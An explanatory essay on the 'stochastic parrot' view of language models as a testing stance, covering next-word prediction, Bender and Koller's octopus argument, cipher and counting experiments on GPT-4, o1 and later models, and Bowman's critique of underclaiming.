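# The stochastic parrot view of language models as a stance for testing them

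## What the phrase means and how language models work

"Stochastic parrot" is a metaphor for a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. It implies that the program repeats patterns of words without understanding what they mean. "Stochastic" means random, but in a way that follows a probability distribution. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors introduced the phrase in March 2021, in a conference paper on the risks of building ever larger language models. The American Dialect Society chose it as its AI-related word of the year for 2023.

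Most of the argument since then has been about whether the description is true. People who test language models also have to decide whether it helps to work as if it were true. A researcher who assumes that a model only recombines familiar text will design different experiments, and trust different results, from one who assumes that it reasons. Some researchers think the parrot assumption makes testing stricter. Others think it makes testers miss what models can do, and a third group would rather start with no default assumption. Much of their disagreement depends on what a language model computes and on which of several claims a speaker means by the phrase.

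### Next-word prediction

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it produces a probability for every token that might come next. Multiplying these step by step gives the probability of a whole text:

P(text) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × … = ∏ P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". To use invented numbers, a model might give the three-token text "The dog barked" a probability of 0.05 for "The" as the first token, 0.01 for "dog" after "The", and 0.1 for "barked" after "The dog". The probability of the whole text is the product of these, 0.00005. "The dog meowed" shares the first two factors, but if "meowed" has a probability of 0.0001 after "The dog", the whole text has a probability of 0.00000005, a thousand times lower.

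In training, developers run existing text through a neural network and compare its probabilities with the token that came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. If the token was "barked", the penalty is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and about 9.2 for a probability of 0.0001. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty. To write new text, the program draws a token at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. "Stochastic" refers to this random draw. Bender said in an interview that the system parrots things back, "but not verbatim" (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025, *Unsafe AI for Education*).

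The formula doesn't determine how the network arrives at its probabilities. Older language models, known as n-gram models, counted how often short word sequences occurred, usually five words or fewer. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token sequences, and any collection of text contains only a tiny fraction of them. Neural networks need another way to assign probabilities when a sequence is missing from their training text. Suppose the text so far is "17 × 24 =". A network might favour "408" because it has stored that exact line, because it has stored fragments of similar sums, or because its parameters carry out something like multiplication. The penalty on that token can be the same in all three cases.

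### Post-training

A base model is a network trained only to predict the next word. If prompted with "What is the capital of Australia?", it may well continue with another quiz question, because the web has many lists of quiz questions. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. They train the network on sample conversations in which someone follows instructions well. They also ask people to compare answers, train a second network to predict those judgments, and adjust the language model to produce answers that the second network rates highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Finally, they set tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests, and reinforce what the model wrote in its successful attempts. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate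 steps before they answer, get much of their skill from this last method.

A post-trained model still produces one token at a time, and the formula still holds mathematically. In a base model, a probability of 0.1 is an estimate of how often existing text continues that way. After training on rewards, it is closer to a tendency to write what earned reward, whether or not anyone had written such a text before. So "it only predicts the next word" is still a fair description of how the model produces text, but it doesn't describe well what the training selected for.

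Deployed products also add web search, calculators, the ability to run code, and other programs that check the output. Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", wrote in 2026 that AI systems of this sort do not count as stochastic parrots, even if the language model inside one might. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio is less sure that the additions matter. Salvaggio's (2026) sentence-by-sentence reading of the 2021 passage in *🎯🦜* uses the example of a chatbot that looks up whether a train has left the station. The timetable makes the chatbot more useful, but it reaches the model as text, like any other prompt, so in Salvaggio's view little changes at the level of meaning. The distinction between model and product matters for testing whichever of them is right, because a result about a base model may not carry over to a product with search and a calculator.

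### The 2021 definition

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) uses the phrase in a section on how synthetic text could harm people. It defines a language model, or "stochastic parrot", as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by "probabilistic information about how they combine, but without any reference to meaning". Bender and colleagues assert that text from a language model has no grounding in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. They argue that readers miss this because people interpret language by building a partial picture of whoever produced it, even when nobody did.

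At the time, this was partly a warning about a use that had barely begun. In the interview with Costello and colleagues, Bender recalled that she and her co-authors felt "on thin ice" because in late 2020 most people used language models as components of larger systems. In automatic transcription, for instance, a language model re-ranked candidate sentences that another component had derived from the sound, so the words still came from a person. Text with no speaker behind it began to look like a product only with GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's models of 2019 and 2020.

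Bender and colleagues knew that these networks were not n-gram counters. They describe the steps from n-grams to word vectors to transformers, the network design behind nearly all current models, and note that transformers can keep a text seemingly coherent over paragraphs. They define a language model by its training task, as any system that learns by predicting strings, so the term covers the whole family. The word "haphazardly" fits this account badly, since these models follow finely tuned probabilities over long contexts, and it has probably encouraged readers to imagine something cruder than the paper describes.

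"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that language models have no intent because their training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". This looks wrong, as much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with others. Salvaggio defends the sentence by reading it as a point about the data, which preserves people's wording but not the intention behind it. Salvaggio finds it hardest to accept the paper's claim that language models have no model of the reader, because RLHF is an industrial effort to fit text to an imagined reader.

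### The octopus and the argument from form

The definition rests on an earlier paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), in which Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system with access only to the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, which pairs each expression e with the communicative intents i it can evoke, and understanding as getting from e to i. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs expressions with their standing meanings s, which stay constant across occasions. Both relations connect language to something outside it. Because training text supplies only the expressions, they conclude that it provides too little signal to learn either relation.

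In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

O manages small talk well, because small talk mostly needs to be coherent. A next describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, and asks about B's experience with it. O has no idea what a rope or a coconut is, but it has noticed that B often replied to similar messages with praise, so it sends some. A is satisfied, having supplied all the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O can't help, because a useful answer requires mapping words to things.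 Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

A companion example uses the programming language Java instead of English. A model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no sample inputs or outputs, and is then asked to execute a program. Bender and Koller admit that the test looks unfair and say this is their point, because the data doesn't include what a program does when it runs.

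Bender and Koller also report colleagues' objections to this argument. One is that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what output a program should give for some input, so the text contains part of the meaning of Java. Bender and Koller grant this, but add that a developer would need to equip the learner to recognise and interpret unit tests. That condition is doubtful, because picking up the regularity without such help would help a network predict code. The concession also applies beyond Java, since ordinary text contains worked sums, recipes with their results, and questions with answers, which tie expressions to consequences much as unit tests do. Another objection is that models are trained on enormous amounts of text. Bender and Koller reply that the quantity doesn't matter, since people keep forming new intents about a changing world and O would have to memorise infinitely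 many replies. This assumes that O can only memorise the data, which is the point their opponents dispute.

The octopus thought experiment is meant to support two conclusions that are easy to confuse. If meaning is defined as a link to things outside language, it follows that a system without such links lacks meaning, however well it talks. The second conclusion is a prediction that the octopus's language will eventually diverge from that of someone who has those links, and that "a sufficiently sensitive test" would reveal the difference. Only the prediction can be tested, and the paper's more specific predictions already have been.

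Later users of the phrase often forget that Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained only to predict strings. They allow that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from data that also mark how pieces of text relate in meaning, as reading-comprehension datasets do, or from text paired with photographs or records of interaction. Post-training on human ratings and checkable tasks supplies information of this kind, and many current models also learn from images. The 2020 argument therefore applies directly to text-only base models, but much less directly to the systems most people now use and test.

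### Metaphor, hypothesis and stance

People use "the stochastic parrot view" to mean three different things. One is a metaphor. Bender told Costello and colleagues that the phrase was meant "to make vivid" that language models handle only the form of language, and that it was better traced to the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, than to the bird. In a May 2026 blog post, Bender wrote that the phrase is a metaphor, not an argument or a hypothesis.

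As an empirical hypothesis, the view is that models answer by completing patterns from training text, not by applying a general procedure or consulting a model of the subject. Bender's disclaimer covers the phrase, but the same idea appears, without the phrase, in a footnote to Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The footnote offers an "alternative hypothesis" to the claim that language models reason, in which the system models the distribution of word forms and repeatedly outputs likely next words, and the people testing it mistake the result for reasoning.

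The third use is as a research stance, a working assumption that a researcher adopts before having the evidence. A stance can be useful even if it is false. Statisticians routinely start from a null hypothesis, such as "this drug has no effect", without believing it, because doing so makes them rule out chance before they announce a discovery. They can also estimate how often the method produces false positives and false negatives. The parrot stance can be evaluated in a similar way. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of arithmetic word problems. A researcher who holds the stance will look for those problems in the training data and rewrite them with new names and numbers. The stance has prevented a false claim if the score then collapses. If the score holds, the only harm is some lost time, unless the researcher refuses to accept the result or never tries harder problems. We can ask how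 often each of these things happens even if the phrase is, as Bender says, only a metaphor.

### The claims under the label

People who call a model a stochastic parrot may be making any of at least eight claims, some of which no experiment can test.

| Claim | What it amounts to | Could a test bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency table | The model looks up how often short word sequences follow one another | Yes; the design of transformers already rules it out |
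| Shortcuts | Apparent skill rests on surface patterns and breaks when problems change | Yes, directly |
| No reasoning | The model lacks the internal operations that make up reasoning | Yes, once someone names the operations |
| Fixed knowledge | Parameters stay frozen after training, so the model cannot revise beliefs | Partly; tests show whether it uses new information in a prompt |
| No grounding | The model's words have no link to things in the world | Partly; tests show whether it can match words to images or events |
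| No goals | The model pursues no ends of its own | Partly; tests show whether behaviour holds to an aim despite obstacles |
| No accountability | Nobody stands behind the words, so they are not real communication | No; it concerns social roles |
| No inner life | The model has no experience or consciousness | Not by a test of ability |

The first claim is the weakest, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) does not make it. In a trivial sense, any model with a limited memory for text is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. But in a language model each state is a whole document, and the network computes the probabilities instead of looking them up as an n-gram model does.

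Accountability mattered a good deal to Bender and colleagues. They suggest distinguishing communicative intent from mere steering of output by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Salvaggio similarly glosses the phrase as "systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and operate without accountability". No exam score or mathematical proof a model produced could refute the claim that it lacks accountability. Bender also told Costello and colleagues that the absence of an inner life is part of what she and her co-authors mean by the phrase.

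Several of the middle claims can become untestable during a conversation. "The model cannot use new information" can be tested, but "the model cannot genuinely update its beliefs" may not be testable if the speaker counts only a change in the parameters as genuine. Critics complain that defenders of the view switch between such versions when the evidence goes against them. The claims about shortcuts and reasoning matter most for testing because they predict that a model will succeed on some problems and fail on others that look equally hard to a person. Grounding also matters when a task depends on the physical world.

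### Words for testing

Researchers usually test and compare language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Bender points out that claims about what models can do are extrapolations from performance on these finite sets. Such extrapolations can go wrong in more than one way.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Researchers have long guarded against it by scoring systems on held-out data, which they kept out of development. This separation is hard to guarantee when the training data include much of the public web, where people post benchmark questions and discuss the answers.

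Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A benchmark can be free of contamination and still lack it. Bender and Koller cite a 2019 experiment by Niven and Kao on BERT, a Google language model that had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Niven and Kao added altered versions of the questions, each with one element negated, so that particular words no longer predicted the right answer. BERT's score fell to the level of guessing, which showed that it had been passing the reasoning test by using word cues. As a rule of thumb, Bender and Koller suggest that if a system scores higher than the rate at which human annotators agree with one another, the task probably contains statistical quirks unrelated to meaning.

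Niven and Kao ran something close to a perturbation test, in which a researcher alters a familiar problem in ways that should not matter to someone who can solve it. Low scores need the same scrutiny as high ones. Linguists and psychologists separate competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does under particular conditions. A model that can do a task may still fail it because the instructions were unclear or the limit on its answer was too short. Researchers try to close this gap through elicitation, which means trying better prompts and tools and allowing more time or repeated attempts.

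## The case for testing models as next-word predictors

In 2021, Bender and colleagues warned that readers imagine a person behind fluent text. A year later, the eloquence of Google's language model LaMDA led one of the company's engineers to claim that it had a sense of self. The Conversation's *Google's powerful AI spotlights a human cognitive glitch* attributes such claims to a persistent habit of linking fluent expression with fluent thought.

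Mitchell (2026), in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, defends the parrot framing as a remedy for the habit of concluding that language models are intelligent because their language is fluent. Mitchell calls this "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name". When output seems human, people also make assumptions about the mechanism behind it and describe it with words such as "thought" and "understanding", which people developed to talk about other kinds of things.

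*Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that people humanise AI too readily but objects that claims about mechanism need their own evidence. The objection is fair, because a model may reason even if its fluency is poor evidence that it does. But as a research stance, the parrot view requires only that testers are prone to read reasoning into fluent text and would benefit from a way to correct for it.

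Judging a language model as we would judge a person is most misleading after a correct answer. If a person decodes one message in a simple cipher, we assume that they know the rule and could decode any other. A tester who makes the same assumption about a model may stop after a few ordinary sentences. Thinking of the model as a next-word predictor gives the tester a reason to continue and suggests where the model might fail.

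### From the training task to a test

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had already turned a similar suspicion into a method in *Embers of Autoregression*. Autoregression is another name for next-word prediction. Their method, the teleological approach (from the Greek *telos*, meaning goal), explains a system by the problem that shaped it. Biologists often reason this way. Clark's nutcracker stores thousands of seeds in the ground and must find them months later, so it should have a better spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends less on stored seeds. Experiments in the 1980s found that it does.

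The method begins by describing the problem a language model had to solve in training. McCoy and colleagues break this problem down into the training task, the training data and the network's architecture. For a standard language model, these are next-word prediction, Internet text and a transformer.

The tester then works out what such training should produce. Neural networks learn statistics, and the training task and data determine that these will be statistics of word sequences. McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions:

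- Models will do better on tasks that are common in Internet text than on rare tasks of equal complexity.
- Models will do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer and probability should be irrelevant.
- Models will sometimes do better when the input is a likely piece of text, but this will matter less than the probability of the answer.

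Finally, the tester looks for tasks that would show these effects. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks that a short, fixed procedure can solve, such as reversing a list of words. Someone who knows the procedure should do about equally well whatever the words are. They also chose tasks unusual enough for the models to make errors, since perfect scores on both versions of a task wouldn't show which version is harder for the model.

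In all three predictions, McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, and they explicitly don't claim that models can't do the harder ones. A tester would have to try the best available prompts to show that a model can't do a task, but can show that one version of a task is harder than another by using the same prompt for both. McCoy and colleagues therefore mostly used simple prompts.

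### The factory and the box

McCoy and colleagues contrast their approach with what they call desideratum-focused evaluation, in which the tester decides what a model should be able to do and then checks whether it can. Most benchmarks work like this. The obvious way to test whether a model can decode rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, is to encode a large sample of real sentences and count how many the model decodes. A careful tester might add punctuation, or letters that wrap around from Z to A. But nearly all real sentences are plausible, so a model could get a high score while failing on implausible ones. A tester who considered only the cipher would have no reason to vary plausibility, because it matters to next-word prediction and not to the cipher.

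McCoy and colleagues look for weaknesses by considering how a model was trained, so they needed no access to a model to decide what to test. The usual methods are white-box attacks, which use a network's parameters to find inputs that break it, and black-box attacks, which use only its inputs and outputs. McCoy and colleagues describe their own approach as "analyzing the factory in which the box was produced". They still recommend testing for desired abilities, but with tests that take the model's training into account.

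OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on the SAT and the GRE, and researchers assembled popular benchmarks from exam questions written for people. Such tests can reveal abilities that models share with people, but they too may miss weaknesses that no person has. McCoy and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers who want to compare models with people first describe a model's behavior using tests based on its training, and only then ask how that behavior resembles a person's.

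Proponents of this view argue that researchers should test a model as a next-word predictor before asking whether it is like a human. Much of what models do is human-like in some respects and not in others, so a researcher who starts with the human comparison can find support for either answer. Questions also usually have one right answer and many wrong ones, so an accurate model will look human on a test designed for people, and that test may include only traps that catch people. Finally, a researcher who assumes the model is the same sort of thing as a person will see its errors as evidence of a weaker person, even when the model works quite differently.

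The comparison may still show that people and models make similar errors. In experiments by other researchers, people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle, replacing an unlikely meaning with a likely one. McCoy and colleagues expect that people would also make some of GPT-4's cipher errors. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4's probability estimates for an event and its opposite did not reliably add up to one, and how the deviations followed patterns similar to those in people. McCoy and colleagues did not test people on the tasks in *Embers of Autoregression*, so the paper contains no direct evidence that people would do better.

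Their stance is also less dismissive than the parrot label suggests. They take no position on whether models capture meaning, and they add that seeing a model as a next-word predictor makes it remarkable that it can decode rot-13 at all.

### Why a likely sentence can beat the right one

A rot-13 message has exactly one correct decoding, so it may seem odd that the plausibility of the sentence could affect the result. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. Let x be the encoded message and y a possible decoding. To compare two candidates, y₁ and y₂, we can write

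P(y₁ | x) / P(y₂ | x) = [P(x | y₁) / P(x | y₂)] × [P(y₁) / P(y₂)]

The first ratio on the right compares how well the candidates fit the encoded letters. The second compares their priors, meaning how likely each candidate is as text before anyone looks at the message. For a perfect decoder, P(x | y) is zero for every wrong candidate, so the prior makes no difference. A network that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives some probability to near misses, so the prior matters.

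In one test, McCoy and colleagues used rot-13 to encode the sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". The encoded forms of "owl" and "own" are "bjy" and "bja", which differ by one letter. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the letters "bjy" are 1,000 times more likely if the word was "owl" than if it was "own", but that "own" is 10,000 times more likely than "owl" to end that sentence in ordinary text. The odds are then 10 to 1 in favour of "own", although the network has strong evidence for "owl".

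If better training makes the letters a million times more likely under "owl", the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of the right answer. But the network would still get it wrong if the wrong word were a billion times more likely than the right one to begin with. On this account, a stronger model should make fewer errors, but those that remain should still tend to be likely text.

At the opposite extreme, a network has barely learned the cipher. Every candidate decoding then fits the letters about equally well, so the output depends almost entirely on the prior. GPT-4 was close to this extreme with a shift of 10. When given an encoded sentence about a doctor of humanities who had founded a university and a newspaper, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

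McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a network computes these two ratios separately. Ku and colleagues place the argument at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns what problem a system solves and leaves open how it solves it. The formula probably doesn't describe behaviour exactly either. On a logarithmic scale, Bayes' rule gives the prior a weight of 1. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports weights between 0.20 and 0.65 for nine models, in prompts that offered evidence for a candidate answer. The weight also depended on the source of the evidence. For Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, it was 0.60 when the evidence came from a user and zero when it came from a tool. Ciphers are a different task, but these results suggest that a prior can affect a model's answers much less than the formula implies.

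### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did in 2023

McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. For the tasks involving sentences, they took 100 ordinary sentences from the news site Global Voices, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length to make a less likely set ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled those words to make a very unlikely set ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). Because models read tokens rather than letters, the researchers also checked that both models could spell. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words correctly.

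The scores below are for GPT-4, a model now several generations old.

| Task | Likely or common version | Score | Unlikely or rare version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Ordinary sentence | 51% | Shuffled words | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 97% | Answer is shuffled words | 53% |
| Decode Pig Latin | Ordinary sentence | 83% | Shuffled words | 28% |
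| Form an acronym | Answer is a common word | 76% | Answer is a rare word | 67% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Apply a formula to a number | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |

Differences in difficulty do not easily explain the cipher result. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which were the most common in a large sample of web text, and under 3% on all the others. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. A shift of 2 should be no harder than a shift of 3, but few people have had a reason to write about it. Likewise, (9/5)x + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while (7/5)x + 31 has no particular use.

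McCoy and colleagues used number sorting as a control to check whether sorting in reverse is harder in itself. In their web sample, alphabetical order came up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while the counts for ascending and descending numerical order were within a factor of about 1.5 of each other. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, at 82% and 80%. If reversal itself were the problem, the scores for numbers should have differed too.

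In the most persuasive test, McCoy and colleagues predicted which mistakes the models would make. Many theories predict that a model will make mistakes on strange sentences, but few predict which ones. The researchers replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with a similar but implausible word, encoded the result in rot-13, and asked the models to decode it. Both models gave the original, plausible word more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 decoded "otters" as "others" in a sentence about wanting to collaborate with them, and "very beige responsibility" as "very big responsibility".

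GPT-4 also failed to identify the hard cases. McCoy and colleagues took fifteen questions it had answered incorrectly, drawn from three of the tasks, and asked it to rate the difficulty of each from 1 to 10. It rated all of them 1.

### Predictions that held weakly or failed

The predicted effect of the input's probability appeared in only some tests. GPT-4 scored 21% when encoding ordinary sentences into rot-13 and 11% when encoding shuffled ones. For reversal, Pig Latin and acronyms, the input's probability had no statistically significant effect on GPT-4's performance. The counting results supported the theory even less. McCoy and colleagues expected models to count letters better than emojis, and common words better than rare ones. Two of the four comparisons across the two models went against these predictions, although the only sizeable effect supported them.

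"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that input probability would matter only sometimes, so mixed results are hard to count against it. Comparing the two directions of rot-13 is a sharper test. Encoding and decoding are the same operation, because two shifts of 13 return each letter to where it started, but ordinary English is the input when encoding and the output when decoding. On ordinary sentences, GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly and encoded only 21%, as expected if output probability matters more than input probability.

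The prediction about answers did hold for counting. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 letters and 17% of the time when there were 29. People write the number 30 more often than 29. Over lists of 1 to 100 items, GPT-4's accuracy depended more closely on how often the number appears in web text than on how large the number is.

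Other results fit less well. Rot-13 was by far the most common shift in the web sample, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training data may differ from their sample. This is plausible, but a weakness of the method is that a tester who can't see the training data can explain away almost any such mismatch. On the Celsius formula, both models improved when the prompt opened with "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input", which added no information. McCoy and colleagues take this as further evidence that models are sensitive to wording, but they had included the sentence as a control and did not predict that it would help.

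One absolute prediction was that models without bodies would struggle to replace each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard. Testing this fairly required a better prompt, so the one used here worked through an example letter by letter. GPT-4 scored 0%. It scored 1% when the prompt included the keyboard layout and 12% when the prompt listed every replacement. Since it failed most of the time even with the complete list, a lack of experience with keyboards can't be the whole explanation.

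### A reasoning model

OpenAI's o1 was a harder test of the theory, because its developers had trained it to solve problems step by step as well as to predict text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, ran some of the same tasks on an early version, o1-preview. It did much better than GPT-4 but was still more accurate when the correct answer was more probable. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

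The gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared with o1. On acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, compared with GPT-4's 3% with second letters. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks had become too easy to show a difference, so they made two of them harder. They gave o1 lists of words that all began with *i*, which forced it to compare later letters, and it was again better at alphabetical than at reverse order. They also compared shifts of 13 and 12 on less likely sentences, and o1 did better with 13.

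In 2023, before o1 existed, McCoy and colleagues had limited their claim to tasks on which models make errors, which weakens the objection that making a test harder until an effect returns is special pleading. They also counted the tokens o1 used in its hidden reasoning, a measure with no ceiling. o1 used far more tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, despite almost identical scores, and more for the rare cipher than for the common one. For the other three kinds of task, the counts were nearly the same for both versions. The evidence from o1 therefore supports a strong effect of how likely the answer is and a much weaker effect of how common the task is.

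### Ciphers and counting since 2025

Later researchers have repeated parts of this work on newer models, though none of the studies below covers all eleven tasks. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) compared how well models decode shift ciphers of English words and of random nonsense words. With a shift of 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o decoded all of the English texts and 28% of the nonsense. With a shift of 9, it decoded 68% of the English and 32% of the nonsense. Musawi and Lu attribute the gap to contamination, suggesting that GPT-4o had memorised how common words look when enciphered. A strong prior over sentences would produce the same gap without memorised words, and their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. GPT-4o also wrote Python programs that decoded every message correctly, so it knew the rule but made mistakes when doing the shifts itself.

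Musawi and Lu also tried two early Chinese reasoning models, whose written reasoning can be read. QwQ-32B often decoded nonsense words, questioned the result because it was nonsense, and ran out of tokens before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 decoded the one nonsense message they gave it, but only after repeatedly objecting that the output "does not make sense in English". In 2024, McCoy and colleagues had guessed that a reasoning model might favour lines of reasoning that lead to plausible answers, and these transcripts look like examples. But a person decoding a secret message would also be suspicious of gibberish, and the prompts gave no hint that gibberish was correct.

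Research on counting has complicated the picture further. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven open models, mostly from 2024, count the items in short lists. One of Alibaba's Qwen models was right every time for lists of 10 but only 5% of the time for lists of 11, where it tended to answer 12, an error that at first sight resembles GPT-4's trouble with 29. All seven models, however, counted random strings better than common English words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, which is the opposite of what an effect of input probability would produce. The models also made different errors on identical prompts, with Qwen favouring even numbers and Meta's Llama counting too low. Ait Hou and colleagues found that OLMo's most common wrong answers were not frequent numbers in a sample of its public training data.

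When a model gave a wrong answer, a simple statistical readout trained on the network's internal activity could usually recover the right one, with an accuracy of 85% to 96%. This resembles the Bayesian account, in which a preference for certain answers outweighs good information about the count. But the preference doesn't seem to come simply from how often people write each number. Next-word prediction, which all seven models had in common, can't by itself explain why they failed in different ways.

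*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models, including recent ones, on counting identical items. In nearly every case, accuracy stayed close to 100% up to some length and then collapsed. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was almost always right up to 317. Beyond the limit, many wrong answers were round numbers, as one would expect if models favor likely outputs. Other answers were off by a fixed amount. In one set of trials, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors, which the frequency of numbers in text doesn't explain.

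Length therefore seems to affect recent models more than it affected GPT-4 in 2023, and familiar numbers bias their answers mainly once they can no longer count accurately. Reasoning did little to help when Dai and Fan compared 77 models with it on and off. The median change in the limit was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on.

### When training includes more than prediction

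In 2023, McCoy and colleagues analysed only next-word prediction and left later training for future work. They reasoned that prediction makes up much more of a model's training and so probably shapes it more. By 2024 they had concluded that a complete analysis must cover every kind of training a system has had. They regard o1's mixed results as what they would expect under this approach, since training on reasoning should improve performance on procedures such as ciphers, and training on text should leave a bias towards likely text. A counting study by Ait Hou and colleagues gives a small example of the two kinds of training acting together: Qwen base models already did better on even-length lists than on odd ones, and instruction training widened the gap.

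A tester who applies this approach to a current reasoning model should ask what developers rewarded as well as what text they used. This makes the approach more defensible but ties it less closely to the parrot view. The tester might reasonably predict that the model will be strongest on problems whose answers a computer can check, and less reliable on similar problems without such a check. Musawi and Lu made a similar guess about GPT-4o, which spelled out its letter-by-letter substitutions when decoding but not when encoding. They suspect that OpenAI had trained it mainly on decoding. Outsiders can't easily confirm such guesses, because developers of the leading models publish few details of their training.

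## The case that the view hides what models can do

A researcher who treats a model as a next-word predictor has good reasons to look for failures, but can conclude too much from them. Bowman (2021) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies language models, often did so. Bowman uses "underclaiming" for claims that imply the best systems are much less capable than they are. It began as a reasonable reaction to experiments such as Niven and Kao's, which showed that impressive scores could depend on word cues and left many researchers wary of any good result. Bowman agrees that hype is a serious problem but thinks attempts to correct it often go too far.

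### Old failures and selected failures

One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 experiment on SQuAD, a benchmark of reading-comprehension questions. Jia and Liang automatically added misleading text to the passages, which fooled many systems but not people. The best system's score fell from 81 to 39 on the harder of two altered sets. Other researchers kept citing the result as a fact about neural networks in general. In 2020, the linguist Tal Linzen cited it to support a statement about "current deep learning systems". But Jia and Liang had tested networks trained from scratch on SQuAD, while newer models first learned from large amounts of other text. XLNet, a model from 2019, scored 69 on the same altered questions.

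Models were still brittle, however. XLNet's score dropped 20 points, from 89, because of changes that didn't fool people. Linzen's broader point, that models behave less consistently than people on unfamiliar material, was probably still right. The citation was misleading mainly about how bad the problem was.

Bowman also sampled ten papers analysing pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, from 2018. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Bowman accepts that careful analysis takes time, but points out that readers will compare the successes of new systems with the weaknesses of old ones. Researchers are also more likely to rerun a test on the next generation of models if earlier models passed it than if they failed. McCoy and colleagues did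 rerun tests that GPT-4 had failed, and found that o1 had almost no trouble with one of them, second-letter acronyms. Anyone who now cites only GPT-4's score as a limit of language models is underclaiming.

Test scores can also understate a model's ability when researchers choose questions because a model gets them wrong. Suppose a model answers 9,500 of 10,000 questions correctly and a researcher builds a test from the 500 it missed. The model will score zero, and a similar model will probably do badly, whatever its general ability. Even a careful person might fail, because people disagree about many language questions and the answer key records only the majority view. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of ability, although the tests can help researchers find gaps in models and training sets.

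This criticism applies to the parrot paper itself. Bender and colleagues cited results on a filtered dataset as evidence that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in systems based on language models. They described the filtering as careful removal of misleading cues. Bowman objects that the filtering algorithm used a group of weak models to decide which questions to keep. Such filtering can distort stronger models' scores by any amount, though these models don't automatically score zero. Niven and Kao's test avoids this problem because they negated questions by a fixed rule, whether or not BERT had answered them correctly.

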